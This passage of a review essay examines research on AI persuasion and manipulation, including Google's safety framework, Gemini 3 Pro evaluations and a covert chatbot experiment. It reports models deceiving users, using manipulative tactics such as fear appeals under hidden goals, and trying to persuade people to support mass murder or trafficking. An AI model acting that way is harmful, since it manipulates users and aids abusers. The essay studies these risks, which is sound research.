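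He also mocked Money Talks for treating a gift to charity as a danger, and pointed out that the team had not even said the charity was fraudulent. He was right that a donation is a poor stand-in for being cheated, since someone who gives £4 to a good cause may be glad of it the next day. Researchers can't ethically cheat participants out of their savings, but they can invent an organisation and reveal the truth afterwards, as a later Google study did.

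Bender and Alkhatib also objected to the language of intent, arguing that words such as "deceive" credit a statistical model of text with a mind. This objection does not change the measured results, since a participant's click or change of belief is the same whether or not the model intended it. It matters more for interpreting the model's hidden reasoning, where a line such as "I will pretend to look it up" is weaker evidence of a plan if the model has no intentions, although it may still help a researcher predict what the model will write next.

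The critics' complaint about peer review was fair. The team released the paper as a preprint, and Alkhatib saw no good reason for experienced Google researchers to avoid outside review. He was annoyed that a paper in *Science* by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others had already cited it. A reviewer might well have questioned the small effect on donations, or asked how many people would have clicked the link without a chatbot. The broader claim that AI can persuade people now has better support, including large experiments that *Science* and *Nature* published in 2025.

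### How persuasion entered Google's safety policy

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but not for persuasion. One commentator found this strange, since DeepMind had just tested Gemini 1.5 for persuasion, and assumed that the company would fix the omission. Another thought the omission was right, arguing that other capabilities were much more likely to enable extreme harm over the next few years and that current tests should concentrate on those.

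Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version of the framework on 22 September. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said DeepMind had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still labels the level "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The four 2024 studies had low stakes, so they could not have shown that a model had reached this level.

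Google recommends securing models that reach the manipulation threshold against theft by insiders and well-resourced groups, but it recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. This is plausible for a long propaganda campaign, but less so for fraud that can empty someone's bank account in an afternoon.

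The documents don't show that the new level resulted from the 2024 studies. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases its account of manipulation on a different 2024 paper, by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, which analyses how generative AI could manipulate people. The work by Phuong that the report cites is a 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness, meaning whether a model can evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. One personal link is Toby Shevlane, who led the 2023 paper on extreme risks and was one of El-Sayed's co-authors.

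Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's manipulative ability with 610 people on Prolific. Some chatted with a model that tried to persuade them of an assigned position and could use a list of manipulative techniques. Others read cards with common arguments. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near the alert threshold, an earlier warning point.

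Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) criticised this reasoning in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Relative to the cards, the odds that a chat would reverse someone's opinion had more than doubled between the two models, but the error bars were too wide for even a change of that size to reach significance. They thought the most likely explanation was that Gemini 3 Pro really was more persuasive.

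They were right that a non-significant result from a small study is weak reassurance, although the wide error bars also make the doubling unreliable. A safety test should be able to rule out a worrying increase, and this one apparently couldn't. The comparison with the alert threshold matters more for Google's decision, but the manipulation section doesn't give a number for that threshold, so outsiders can't check how close the result came to it.

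### A larger test in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested the new method on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, running nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can weigh. By that definition, the lies in Web of Lies would count as manipulation, but an honest appeal in Money Talks would not.

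Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, a condition they called explicit steering. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one involving money.

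The studies covered three subjects:

- **Public policy:** people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a non-profit organisation, which the researchers had invented.
- **Finance:** people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus.
- **Health:** people chose between two invented food supplements. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

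The table shows where the chats differed significantly from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | More often with both prompts | More often with both, especially explicit steering | Less often without explicit steering |
| View reversed | More often with both prompts | More often with both prompts | More often with explicit steering only |
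| Signed or asked for advice | More often with both prompts | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Committed money | No significant difference | More often with both prompts | No significant difference |

The policy chats changed opinions and produced signatures, but didn't significantly increase donations. As in Money Talks, it seems to have been easier to influence people than to get them to commit money. Finance was the exception, though investing a bonus in the hope of doubling it is quite different from donating it.

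Akbulut and colleagues concluded that success in one subject does not predict success in another, so developers should test each high-stakes use separately. The advice is sensible, but the reason for the differences is unclear. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, which made the model's task harder. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

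The comparison between countries needs more caution. For every outcome in every subject, the results differed between at least two countries, and India was usually the one that differed. But these tests compared how often people changed their views or acted, not how much the chatbot added to the effect of the cards. If people in India are more willing to sign petitions, they would differ from people in Britain even if Gemini had the same effect in both places.

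The researchers also measured propensity, defined as how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. They used another language model to check Gemini's replies in the policy chats, and it found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering. It also found them in 8.8% of replies without explicit steering, even though the model had been told to pursue a hidden goal but not to manipulate anyone.

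More than tripling the number of manipulative replies did not make Gemini significantly more persuasive on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting, which would make the tactics look less effective than they were. Still, developers can't safely substitute counts of manipulative phrases for studies with people.

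The lack of a difference also means that ordinary argument may explain much of the model's success. The main outcome measures count any change of view, whether it came from manipulation or good reasons. The study is therefore better evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can persuade people in pursuit of a hidden goal than that it does so through manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues addressed several of the objections to the 2024 tests by using more realistic subjects, having a baseline for every outcome and including people outside the West. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google was releasing the materials needed to repeat the method. The objection about context still applies in part, because the research did not test AI as a tool for writing the material in an influence campaign, which is close to the example that Phuong's team had set aside.

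### Whether models agree to persuade

The capability studies do not test whether a model's safeguards would stop a malicious user. King noted that the March 2026 research did not test safeguards on forbidden topics such as terrorism, which Google tests separately. Kowal and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards of this kind by asking models to persuade someone to support plainly harmful acts, including mass murder, torture and human trafficking, and counting how often the models tried.

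Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in almost every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so 35% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero. The original prompt described the exercise as a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When the researchers removed both statements, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time. It tried about 90% of the time on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one.

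Outside testers working with Google had obtained more reassuring results. They gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harms to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference. Kowal and colleagues had earlier found that leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but that many complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit it.

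The researchers did not test whether the arguments worked, which would have been unethical. They measured Gemini's willingness to follow a harmful instruction, so their result is little evidence of what the model would do without one. The result matters for policy because Google's framework treats a model below every critical level as acceptable to release, at least for the severe risks the framework covers. A modestly persuasive model that rarely refuses could stay below those levels and still help a terrorist recruiter, who needs only a few successes. Google has to address that case through its other safety rules.

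### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all persuasion experiments, including the four from 2024, participants have agreed to talk to the model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people choose their own subjects. One reason for concern was that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company could attempt something similar more subtly.

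The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

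The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

Much of the difference came from having few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but the share reached only 60% by the end. Velez and colleagues concluded that ordinary survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users discuss politics.

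Lack of opportunity can't fully explain the small effect, though. If the covert version had no effect on people who never saw the subject come up, its average effect on the other 60% was about 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Staying hidden also weakened the chatbot's arguments, because it could raise basic income only in passing and at most once in a relevant session.

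The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. In a separate test on the same service, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured social media. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded too, but 20 of them would have to fade to bring the effect down to 1 point.

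The experiment is reassuring about the risk of a company covertly steering its users' politics, but much less so about fraud, because a scammer chooses the subject and starts the conversation.
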